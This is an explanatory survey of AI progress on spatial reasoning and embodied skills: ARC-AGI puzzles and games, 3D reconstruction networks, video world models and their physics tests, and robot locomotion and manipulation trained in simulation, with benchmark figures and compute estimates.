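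Raising scores with inference compute was still expensive a year later. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. The winner of that year's contest for open-source systems scored 24% but cost only $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

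In the games, more reasoning can save money. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the cost of the whole test from about $38,000 to $26,000, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2%, better than at low effort, but the test cost about $50,000. People were much cheaper, as ARC Prize paid them roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

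### Program search and the software around the model

Another method has the model write short programs. For the puzzle above, a program might find every black cell that has no black path to the edge of the grid and turn it yellow. The system runs each program on the example pairs and discards those that give a wrong output. Checking a program takes almost no computing power, so the system can try thousands of candidates. Ryan Greenblatt used this method in June 2024 and scored 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $40,000, according to ARC Prize's community leaderboard. Six months later Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% for $2,900 with a genetic algorithm, which builds new programs from the most successful earlier ones.

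Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to games with Schema, software that has a language model write a game's rules as a program and compare the program's predictions with what happens on the screen. The model corrects the program when a prediction fails, and runs it to plan moves before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 95.4% with Schema, without being retrained. The higher score is inflated because the software replayed games that had gone badly at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, and because anyone can study the public games while designing such software.

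Much of the apparent need for more inference compute on ARC-AGI-3 came from models losing their earlier reasoning. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself from one turn to the next. OpenAI's adapted setup preserves the rest of the reasoning too, and condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. They also raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning effort setting.

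Entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize contest had little hardware and no internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% a year earlier, and that the best ARC-AGI-3 entry scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboards. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest chips for the puzzles and one larger chip for the games. The model wrote and tested programs, and in the games it also kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices rather than to any single component.

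Better methods explain a large part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, since the same trained models gained 37 points or more from different software. But new models alone raised the best score on the standard setup from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. The companies publish too little about their training to show whether compute, reinforcement learning or practice on similar games contributed most to that gain.

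### The Tiny Recursive Model

Frieder's entry still depended on a large model that someone else had paid to train. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters and was not trained on language. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a set of working numbers. A small network updates the working numbers several times, using the puzzle and the current guess, and then revises the guess. The model repeats this cycle up to 16 times with the same network, so it can perform a long computation with few parameters.

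It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, where a full run cost $252, or about $2 per puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a similar earlier design with 27 million parameters, scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde later matched the ARC-AGI-1 result with a small Transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. At the card's full speed of about 2 × 10^14 operations a second, the training would take about 10^18 FLOP, nearly a billion times less than GPT-6 Astra's.

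These results show that a suitable algorithm can replace an enormous amount of compute on a narrow task. Both networks learned from ARC puzzles and can solve only those, and their training included the example pairs from the puzzles they were tested on. Vakde's network also receives each cell's row and column, which helps it with the layout. Neither network scored above 8% on ARC-AGI-2, which large models have nearly solved.

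### Do the games show embodied skill?

A robot in front of an unfamiliar machine has much the same problem as a player of these games. It has to press something, see what changes, infer the mechanism and plan a series of actions. Real trials are slow and can break things, so it helps to learn from few of them. In these games, GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. It also kept track of things that a robot needs to know. In one note, it recorded the player's coordinates and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

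There is also some evidence that the spatial part of the games is an obstacle for models. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five, while leading models at the time scored close to zero on the originals. The comparison is crude, because some of the logic was spatial and was lost in the rewriting. Short strings also take up much less of a model's memory than grids of 4,096 cells, and memory turned out to matter a great deal.

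One argument against using these games to judge spatial and embodied ability is that they leave out many difficulties of the physical world. A grid has no depth, and the model receives its numbers without noise or blur. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas a real drawer may stick. The game also waits while the model thinks, so the model never has to act as quickly as it would to catch a falling cup. Models can exploit the grid's exactness by turning geometry into algebra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 came up with equations for reflections. For instance, a model can mirror a seven-column grid by replacing column x with column 8 − x, without picturing the grid. This is a legitimate way to reason about space, but it needs exact coordinates, which models still struggle to extract from photographs.

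ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Robot tests are more direct evidence. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%. General-purpose models are therefore improving at controlling robots as well as at games. This would be expected if the two share some skills, but broader training could also have improved each separately. The same model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so discovering rules and planning from a known layout, though useful to a robot, were evidently not enough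 on Ember-0.

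## Rebuilding and simulating three-dimensional scenes from video

In a real room, unlike in the ARC games, software has to calculate coordinates from photographs or video. This task, called reconstruction, produces a set of points in space and the camera's position for each picture. A robot also has to predict how the scene will change if it closes its gripper or drives forward, and a model that does this is called a world model.

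### Matching points between photographs

For decades, reconstruction software worked in stages. It found distinctive points in each photograph, such as the corner of a table, and matched them across photographs. It used many matches to calculate how the camera had moved, and then worked out how far away each point was. Suppose the camera moved half a meter sideways and the table corner shifted by 200 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the corner is 1,000 × 0.5 / 200 = 2.5 meters away. A matching error of 10 pixels would change the answer to about 2.4 or 2.6 meters.

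The next stage, bundle adjustment, reduces such errors. It shifts the estimated positions of all the cameras and points together until the points, projected back into the photographs, are as close as possible to where the software found them. Another program then fills in the surfaces between the points. The scale remains unknown unless somebody supplies a real distance, because photographs of a doll's house can match those of a full-sized house.

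Each stage of reconstruction passes its errors on to the next. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) states that the stage that estimates camera positions often fails with few photographs, shiny surfaces or little camera movement.

### One network instead of several stages

DUSt3R replaced most of these stages with one neural network. It takes two photographs and outputs a 3D point for every pixel, with both sets of points in the coordinates of the first camera. The matches and camera positions can then be calculated from these points. The network learned from 8.5 million pairs of images with known geometry and has no rules of perspective programmed into it. The geometry came from depth sensors, simulated rooms and the older software.

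The researchers started from a network already trained to fill in hidden parts of one picture using another view of the same scene. Without this pre-training, a low-resolution version had 2.7 to 4.2 times as much error in locating the camera at five outdoor landmarks.

DUSt3R handles only two pictures at a time. For ten pictures, it processes up to 45 pairs and then spends several seconds aligning the results. VGGT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the alignment step by taking in all the pictures at once, up to a few hundred. Its layers alternate between comparing patches within each picture and across all of them. It outputs the camera positions, the distance to every pixel and the 3D points together.

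VGGT has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 17 datasets of real and simulated scenes. Training took nine days on 64 A100 chips. At about 1.2 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the training used roughly 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 150,000 times less than the training of GPT-6 Astra.

The team compared methods on ten images per scene from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos that none of the methods had been trained on. The score, out of 100, measures how accurately a method recovers the cameras' directions and movements.

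| Method | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| COLMAP, the standard older software, with learned matching | 45.2 | about 15 s |
| DUSt3R | 67.7 | about 7 s |
| MASt3R, DUSt3R's successor | 76.4 | about 9 s |
| VGGT | 85.3 | about 0.2 s |
| VGGT with bundle adjustment | 93.5 | about 1.8 s |

More data probably explains little of VGGT's lead over MASt3R, since Wang, Chen and colleagues say the two training sets are broadly comparable in size and diversity. The network's design mattered a great deal. Among versions with the same number of parameters, one that alternated between single pictures and the whole set had an average error of 0.709 on another test, compared with 0.827 for one that always compared all the pictures and 1.061 for a third design. Bundle adjustment still added eight points, so the network had not learned everything that the explicit geometry captures.

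Better algorithms have also made reconstruction faster. VGGT compares every image with every other, so going from 10 to 200 images multiplies its running time by about 60. *VGG-T³* (2026) describes a network whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of images. The network reconstructed a scene from 1,000 images in 58 seconds, while VGGT needed more than 11 minutes.

More compute and data help as well. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) reports that accuracy improved steadily, roughly along a power law, as the network grew from 0.2 to 10 billion parameters and the training set from a few thousand to two million sequences. The new model handles moving scenes much better than VGGT, which failed when objects changed shape substantially. A better design brought the large gains of 2025, and a year later the same general approach was still improving with scale, so reconstruction seems not to have been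 limited by any single input.

### Predicting in pixels or in a compressed form

A world model receives the current scene and an action, such as "move the gripper 5 centimeters left", and predicts what comes next. It learns to do this from recordings, whereas a physics simulator uses laws of motion written by programmers. Some world models generate the next video frame pixel by pixel. A person can watch the result, but the model uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details that seldom matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

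Other world models predict a representation, a compressed list of numbers describing the scene. The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, developed at Meta by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025). During pre-training, the network predicts the representation of hidden parts of a video clip from the visible parts. A network that gave every scene the same representation would always predict correctly without learning anything useful. To prevent this, the targets come from a second copy of the network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

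The training set contained over a million hours of internet video and a million images. Assran and colleagues measured how much each change raised the average score on six tests of recognizing actions and objects. Going from 2 million to 22 million training samples added 1.0 point, enlarging the network from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. Using longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points and the score to 88.2%. In a separate experiment, selecting the more useful YouTube clips raised the score by 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in data did.

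The team trained on short, blurry clips for most of the run and switched to long, sharp ones near the end. Training on the long, sharp clips throughout would have taken 8.4 times as long, or about 60 years of one chip's time.

### How V-JEPA 2 plans a movement

To teach the model what a robot's actions do, the researchers then froze the video network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of teleoperation recordings from a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens or closes.

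To move a cup, the robot receives a photograph of the desired result. The system converts the photograph and the current camera image into representations. It then samples 800 random actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and measures how far each prediction is from the goal. It samples 800 new actions similar to the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and starts again.

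Replanning after every movement makes up for imprecise predictions. In one example, the arm needed to move 10 centimeters, but the best move according to the predictions was about 5 centimeters in the same direction. The arm can still reach the goal by moving again.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, an imitation-learning model, and an early version of Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video-generating world models. These are the results from the laboratory where they tested all three, with ten attempts per task.

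| Model | Data before robot fine-tuning | Time per action | Reach a position | Grasp cup / box | Pick and place cup / box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | over 1 million robot recordings | n/a | 100% | 10% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Cosmos | 20 million hours of video | 4 minutes | 80% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1 million hours of video | 16 seconds | 100% | 60% / 20% | 80% / 50% |

V-JEPA 2's lead is partly due to speed. On the same graphics card, it evaluated about 500 possible actions a second and Cosmos about 3, so Cosmos had to choose from a tenth as many. The amount of training video does not explain the lead, since Cosmos had trained on far more. The comparison also has weaknesses. Meta was testing its own model, ten attempts is a small sample, and apparently nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot this way before.

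V-JEPA 2 also needed a lot of human help. For picking and placing, people supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning without these photographs is harder because prediction errors build up over several steps and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

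### Newer world models

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates scenes that a person can explore with a keyboard. The survey *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces its development. The first Genie learned from internet videos to produce controllable two-dimensional scenes, and Genie 2 produced roughly three-dimensional ones from a single picture. Genie 3 generates a scene from a written description, runs it at 24 frames a second and keeps it coherent for minutes. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*, it generates one frame at a time, taking into account up to a minute of what came before. Google has since opened *Project Genie*, a prototype based on this work, to some of its paying subscribers. The model itself is closed, and the outside benchmark *WorldRoamBench* (2026) treats it as a black box, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress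 came from compute, data or methods.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), released in September, combines reconstruction with generation. It accepts text, images, video and 3D data, and assigns each input picture a position in space before generating new views. In one of the company's examples, the model generated an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. It showed the garden correctly but invented the buildings. Adding a photograph of the cottage and another of the main house corrected them. Plausible guesses are acceptable for film-making, but a robot relying on them could drive into a wall that the model left out.

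World Labs says that Atlas beats specialized reconstruction models, that its performance improves with more training compute, and that it expects this trend to continue. These are the company's findings about its own product. VGGT-Ω reports a trend in the same direction, but "improves" could mean a large or very small gain per doubling of compute.

Ropedia W0, from October 2026, is a model for robots that the Singapore company Ropedia developed with four universities. 智东西's *NTU华人教授团队发布世界模型，五大评测领先英伟达Cosmos 3* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the training data includes about 10,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint and 3,000 hours from robots. Human hands and robot grippers move differently, so the team draws each as a simple skeleton in the picture and adds the camera's path. This lets one model learn from people, robot arms and humanoids.

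Ropedia's team compared Ropedia W0 with Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super on how closely the predicted video matched the real recording. On one benchmark, Ropedia W0 scored 17.36 decibels without further training, while Cosmos3-Super scored 15.73 after training on all of that benchmark's data. The 1.63-decibel difference corresponds to about 31% less squared pixel error. On a second benchmark, Ropedia W0 scored 19.55 and Cosmos3-Super scored 18.46. Ropedia's team made all of these measurements, so the results are weak evidence about how good Cosmos 3 is.

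The team's tests on variants of its own model are more useful for separating the inputs. Predictions of human video kept improving as the team added human video to the pre-training. Moving from a version with 5 billion parameters to one that uses 14 billion at a time raised the score from 19.83 to 21.98 decibels, or about 39% less squared error. Both data and compute were evidently still helping at this size, though the larger version also has a different architecture.

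### Scaling laws for world models

The most careful measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study presented at the ICML conference in 2025. It used 8.6 years of recorded play from the video game *Bleeding Edge*, including both the pictures and the players' controller actions. Its world models predicted the next picture, while its other models copied the player by predicting the next action. The world models' error fell along smooth curves like those of language models.

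The researchers then fitted formulas for the network size and amount of data that make the best use of a compute budget C. The best network size grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b, where a and b add up to about one. Both exponents depended heavily on the tokenizer, which turns each picture into tokens, and on the network's design. The last two columns show what the fitted values imply for a hundredfold increase in compute.

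| Task and input | a (network) | b (data) | Growth in network | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next picture, 256 tokens per picture | 0.49 | 0.51 | 10× | 10× |
| Predict the next picture, 540 tokens per picture | 0.62 | 0.37 | 17× | 5× |
| Copy the player, 540 tokens per picture | 0.32 | 0.68 | 4× | 23× |
| Copy the player, one list of numbers per picture | 0.66 | 0.34 | 21× | 5× |

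With 256 tokens per picture, the world model's size and training data are best increased equally, as researchers recommended for language models in 2022. With 540 tokens, each token carries less information and is easier to predict, and the best balance shifts toward larger networks. The same shift appeared in smaller experiments with robot recordings and even with text, where the best networks were larger for predicting single letters than for predicting word fragments.

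A network gets much less feedback when it learns to copy the player than when it learns to predict pictures. Each moment of play has 556 tokens, 540 for the picture and 16 for the action, so the network gets feedback on 3% of the tokens when copying and 97% when predicting pictures. Copying therefore requires much more data before a larger network is useful. Replacing the 540 picture tokens with a single list of numbers reverses this result, because the network then does far less computation per action and a small one soon reaches its limit. So a developer cannot reuse the balance between data and compute from someone else's robot model unless both models process pictures in the same way.

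There is reason to trust the curves for world models, because when Pearce and colleagues trained a network of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the earlier runs, the result closely matched their prediction. The exact exponents are less certain, since a second fitting method gave 0.78 instead of 0.62 for the world model with 540 tokens, and 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the last row of the table.

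The formulas also assume that the network never trains on the same example twice, which is realistic with years of game recordings but not with 62 hours from a robot arm. They predict error on recorded data. Lower error was associated with better-looking video, with correlations of around 0.8, but the study did not test whether an agent planning with the model would succeed more often.

### Do video models learn physics?

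The main objection to learning world models from video is that the models may learn what events look like without learning the physical laws behind them. If so, their predictions could fail when a robot meets something unusual. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. The model generated the rest of each video from its first three frames, and software then measured how fast the balls moved.

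For a ball rolling at constant speed, the error was 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range and 0.427 when they were outside it. The measuring software alone accounts for 0.010 of the 0.012. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized network had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

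The mistakes suggest that the model was copying the most similar training video. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, it sometimes made a slow ball reverse mid-video for no reason. Another model, which had seen only red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square as soon as it began generating. It made this kind of error in all 1,400 test cases. When the models matched a new scene to training scenes, color mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape.

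More varied data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight kinds of objects, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four of them in each video. After the model trained on 6 of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. That figure fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. A smaller network trained on the same 60 failed 24% of the time. The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, but variety probably mattered more than volume, because the model trained on only 6 combinations already had a failure rate of just 3% on the combinations it had seen.

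These results leave a way forward, because a model trained on enough variety will seldom have to go beyond its training data. The networks in the experiment had at most 456 million parameters and trained only on simple shapes, whereas commercial video models train on a huge range of scenes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3, a Google video generator, can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. But bouncing balls are common in online video, so this example does not test whether the model can go beyond its training data. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises another problem, which is that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the written prompt included the fall.

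Many tests are too lenient to settle the matter. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys. Nothing may float or pass through a solid object, for example, but a ball that falls at half the correct acceleration could still earn full marks. The stricter *WMEval* (2026) compares world models with physical simulations. On one measure of whether things moved in the right direction, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfect), Project Genie scored 0.98 or more in two scenes but averaged −0.33 in a third, which involved a rolling ball. Such uneven results more than a year after Genie 3 appeared suggest that the objection still applies.

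For robots, a more practical test is whether the predictions lead to better actions. Ropedia used W0 to predict the outcomes of several possible actions, and the robot carried out the most promising one. On a real humanoid, this raised average task progress from 45% for the best ordinary control model to 55%, and in simulation from 85% to 92%. V-JEPA 2 also chose useful actions but limited each movement to about 13 centimeters because larger ones were rare in the training data.

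## Teaching robots to walk in simulation

Nobody has recordings of the joint commands that would make a newly built robot walk, so developers usually create the practice data in a physics simulator, where copies of the robot learn by trial and error. The simulator can supply as much practice as the available chips can compute. More computing power therefore provides more training data, though the same amount of computing helps far more with learning to walk than with learning to use hands.

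### How a robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross rough ground. They started with a digital copy of the robot that included its joints, its motors and the sizes and masses of its parts. Calculating contacts takes up much of a simulator's time, so they limited contacts to the copy's feet, lower legs, knees and body.

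They then placed 4,096 copies of the robot on a landscape of slopes, stairs and obstacles, and ran the whole simulation on a single graphics chip. One neural network, the controller, steered every copy. The network received each robot's speed, tilt and joint angles fifty times a second, along with the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot, and set a target angle for each joint.

Each robot had to walk at a given speed in a given direction. Its main reward was e^(−d²/0.25), where d is the difference between the required and actual velocity in meters per second. A robot that should walk at 1 m/s earns 0.02 for standing still, 0.37 for moving at 0.5 m/s and 0.96 for 0.9 m/s. Even an accidental lurch in the right direction earns more than standing still, so the network can start learning from random movements. Smaller terms penalized bobbing, jerky motion and bumps to the knees.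 No term prescribed a gait, but the robots always ended up trotting.

The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network after every half second of simulated time. Ground friction varied between robots, and each robot received a random push every ten seconds and noisy sensor readings. Robots that crossed their patch of terrain moved to a harder one, while those that covered less than half the required distance returned to an easier one. Step height increased with difficulty, from 5 to 20 centimeters.

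After 1,500 adjustments, the team loaded the network into the real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs without further training. The real ANYmal's map of the ground, built from laser scans, was worse than the simulated one, so the team limited the robot's speed to 0.6 m/s.

Training took less than 20 minutes on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, during which the copies accumulated about 34 days of walking. Training for flat ground took less than 4 minutes. At its full speed of about 4 × 10^13 operations a second, the card would perform about 5 × 10^16 operations (FLOP) in 20 minutes, roughly one twenty-billionth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

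### Randomization and the sim-to-real gap

A skill learned in simulation often performs worse on a real robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Gears wear, signals arrive late, and floors are more slippery than in the simulator. Randomization addresses this gap by training one network in many slightly different simulations, in the hope that the real world falls within their range.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI tested this on a much harder problem. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the network had to turn them with a five-fingered hand. Training began with a single version of the simulated hand and cube. The system widened the range of some property, such as friction or the size of the cube, whenever the network did well, and narrowed it whenever the network did badly. By the end, gravity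 varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (it is 9.8 on Earth).

The team measured the effect of this automatic randomization on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. They trained two networks for the same time on the same hardware, one with automatic ranges and one with ranges that people had chosen for an earlier version of the hand. In simulation, the network with automatic ranges reached 40.5 targets in a row and the one with manual ranges reached 42.5. On the real hand, the automatic version averaged 13.3 and the manual version 2.7. Each network had only ten real trials, and people could have retuned the manual ranges for the new hardware. Still, with compute held fixed, the method of randomizing made a large difference on the real hand that did not appear in simulation.

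Randomization mattered even more for vision. A network trained on simulated pictures without randomization was off by 4 degrees when estimating the cube's orientation in simulation and by 129 degrees on real photographs. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

In ten trials with the full Rubik's cube, the best network, helped by sensors inside the cube, completed 15 face turns six times and a full sequence of 26 turns twice. With cameras alone, it completed 15 turns twice and never completed 26. Training used 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and continued for several months while the team improved the system. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, roughly 140,000 times as much as ANYmal needed.

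### Faster chips or a better simulator?

Most earlier systems ran the physics on ordinary processors and only the neural network on a graphics chip. Moving data between the two could take up to 50 times as long as the graphics chip's own work. Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that keeps the physics, the rewards and the training on the graphics chip. Their controller trained in 20 minutes, 36 to 360 times faster than earlier controllers for rough ground, which had taken 12 to 120 hours.

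Most of this speedup came from software that made fuller use of existing hardware, although it depended on chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In an experiment on a single chip, the researchers increased the number of simulated robots from 128, about as many as earlier systems handled. Training time fell almost in proportion as the number rose to about 4,000, which implies a speedup of up to 32-fold on the same chip. The slower results were only about a year old, so chips had had little time to improve.

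The remaining gain, up to about tenfold, is harder to attribute. It includes the time saved on data transfers, changes to the training algorithm, and a less ambitious goal. Rudin and colleagues wanted fast training rather than the most robust controller, and they describe the controller that took 120 hours to train as outstandingly robust in bad conditions.

By 2025, humanoids took no longer to train than ANYmal had. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used one RTX 4090, a gaming card with about twice the nominal speed of the A6000. They attribute the short training time to algorithms that reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each adjustment to the controller. The controllers ran on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

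### Robots that walk with damaged legs

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, practically every company that makes humanoids now teaches them to walk this way. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2025, describes thousands of simulated Figure 02 robots that gathered years of practice in a few hours. The company added a reward for resembling recorded human walking, with heel strikes and swinging arms. On the real robot, a feedback loop corrects the motors' force about a thousand times a second. The same network ran on ten real robots without adjustment. Figure gives no fall rates, so the controller's reliability is hard to judge.

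*The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that the startup Skild AI trained one controller on 100,000 different simulated bodies, for about a thousand years of simulated time. The engineers then cut off the lower legs of a real four-legged robot whose design was not in the training data. The robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began swinging its thighs much further and walked. When they locked a knee on another robot, it tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking within two or three seconds. The network adapts in these few seconds without changing its parameters, because it keeps a record of its recent commands and their results.

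*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) measured how much this memory matters by testing Skild's design in simulation on ten existing robots that it had not trained on. A score of 1 meant reaching the goal. The design averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while controllers trained for each specific robot averaged 0.99. An older type of network with the same training averaged 0.37. A network with a short memory averaged 0.78, even though it received the measurements of each robot's body. Varied training data evidently helped little without an algorithm that could exploit it.

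### Humanoids that copy human movements

Many of the best recent humanoid controllers learn to imitate recordings of people moving, which lets one network walk, crouch and dance. The reward depends on how closely the simulated robot matches the recorded pose at each moment. This method needs some real data, but the recordings only have to show the movement, because the network learns the motor commands in simulation.

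Nvidia's *SONIC* (2025) used 700 hours of motion capture and 21,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip). The researchers enlarged the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters and found that performance rose steadily with compute and more varied data. In *Humanoid-GPT* (2026), a real Unitree G1 performed four dances that were not in its training data, with accuracy close to that in simulation.

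A better algorithm soon removed most of the need for compute, which SONIC had made look like the limiting input. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) first trained a world model to imitate an ordinary physics simulator. A computer can use this model to calculate which small change to each command would improve the movement, rather than finding it by trial and error. After 3 hours of training on one chip, the resulting controller beat one that had trained for 7 days on 128 chips. It failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, compared with 179 for the older controller, and after 9.8 hours on two chips it failed on none. The team puts the reduction in compute at more than a thousandfold. A scaling curve is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a skill requires, because a new algorithm can change the curve.

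Humanoids have also become much faster. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports a time of 9.39 seconds in August, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Three days later, ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported 8.86 seconds. In April, a robot won the Beijing half-marathon in 50:26, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that only six of 21 humanoids had finished that race a year earlier. Speed also depends on motors and batteries, so these times don't show how much the controllers improved. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists regard sprinting as the easy part.

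### Why hands are harder

A robot learning to walk earns some reward for each bit of progress, but one learning to hammer in a nail earns nothing until it has touched the hammer, gripped it, lifted it and hit the nail. If random movements got each of these four steps right 1% of the time, the robot would complete the task once in 100 million attempts. Programmers can add rewards for each step, but this takes a lot of work and they have to start over for the next task, although language models can now write some of these rewards.

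*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) compared these options on a simulated hand with 24 joints. People wearing a virtual reality headset and a sensor glove recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, except for the pen task, where an already trained controller produced the demonstrations. The network first imitated the demonstrations, then practiced by trial and error. During practice, training still favored the demonstrated movements, but less so over time. The table shows how much simulated robot time was needed to reach 90% success.

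| Task | Reward for success only | Rewards for each step | Reward for success only, plus 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer in a nail | never learned | 50 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Open a door | never learned | 16.2 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Move a ball | never learned | 98 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Turn a pen | 322 hours | 96 hours | 3.3 hours |

For the hammer task, 25 human demonstrations made learning about eight times faster, replaced the hand-written rewards and led to more natural movements. When trained by imitation alone, the network often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The team tested the results only in simulation, not on a real hand.

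Objects are also harder to simulate than floors. A foot meets the ground at a few points, and a small error in friction usually changes the step only slightly, but fingers touch an object in many places that keep changing, and a small error can determine whether it slips. OpenAI's first simulated Rubik's cube jammed too easily because its blocks had perfectly sharp edges, so the team had to bevel every edge by about 1.4 millimeters. Cloth and fluids are harder still because they can bend or flow in so many ways. A hand usually needs cameras too, so the simulated images must also look realistic, whereas ANYmal needed only a height map.

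Robot arms trained in simulation still often fail at real tasks. *AffordSim* (2026) trained five control methods entirely in simulation and tested each with ten real attempts per task on four tasks. The best method succeeded in 25% of attempts on average. It put a banana on a plate in 40% of attempts, poured from a scoop in 30% and hung a mug on a rack in 10%. The methods and tasks ranked similarly in simulation, so the sim-to-real gap was probably not the only difficulty.

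### Can more variety close the gap?

Some researchers believe that enough variety in simulation will overcome the gap for hands as well. They include Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a large study at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and Deepak Pathak, chief executive of Skild AI. Skild's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* argues that robots need trillions of examples, far more than real-world recording can supply in the near future. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation.

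The Allen Institute study *MolmoB0T* (2026) generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot movements in 94,200 environments with random lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. Scripted planners, given the exact position of every object, picked things up and opened doors, and the system kept only the successful attempts. MolmoBot, a vision-language model extended to output movements, then learned to imitate these attempts. This avoids the problem of rare rewards in trial-and-error learning, but only for tasks that somebody can script.

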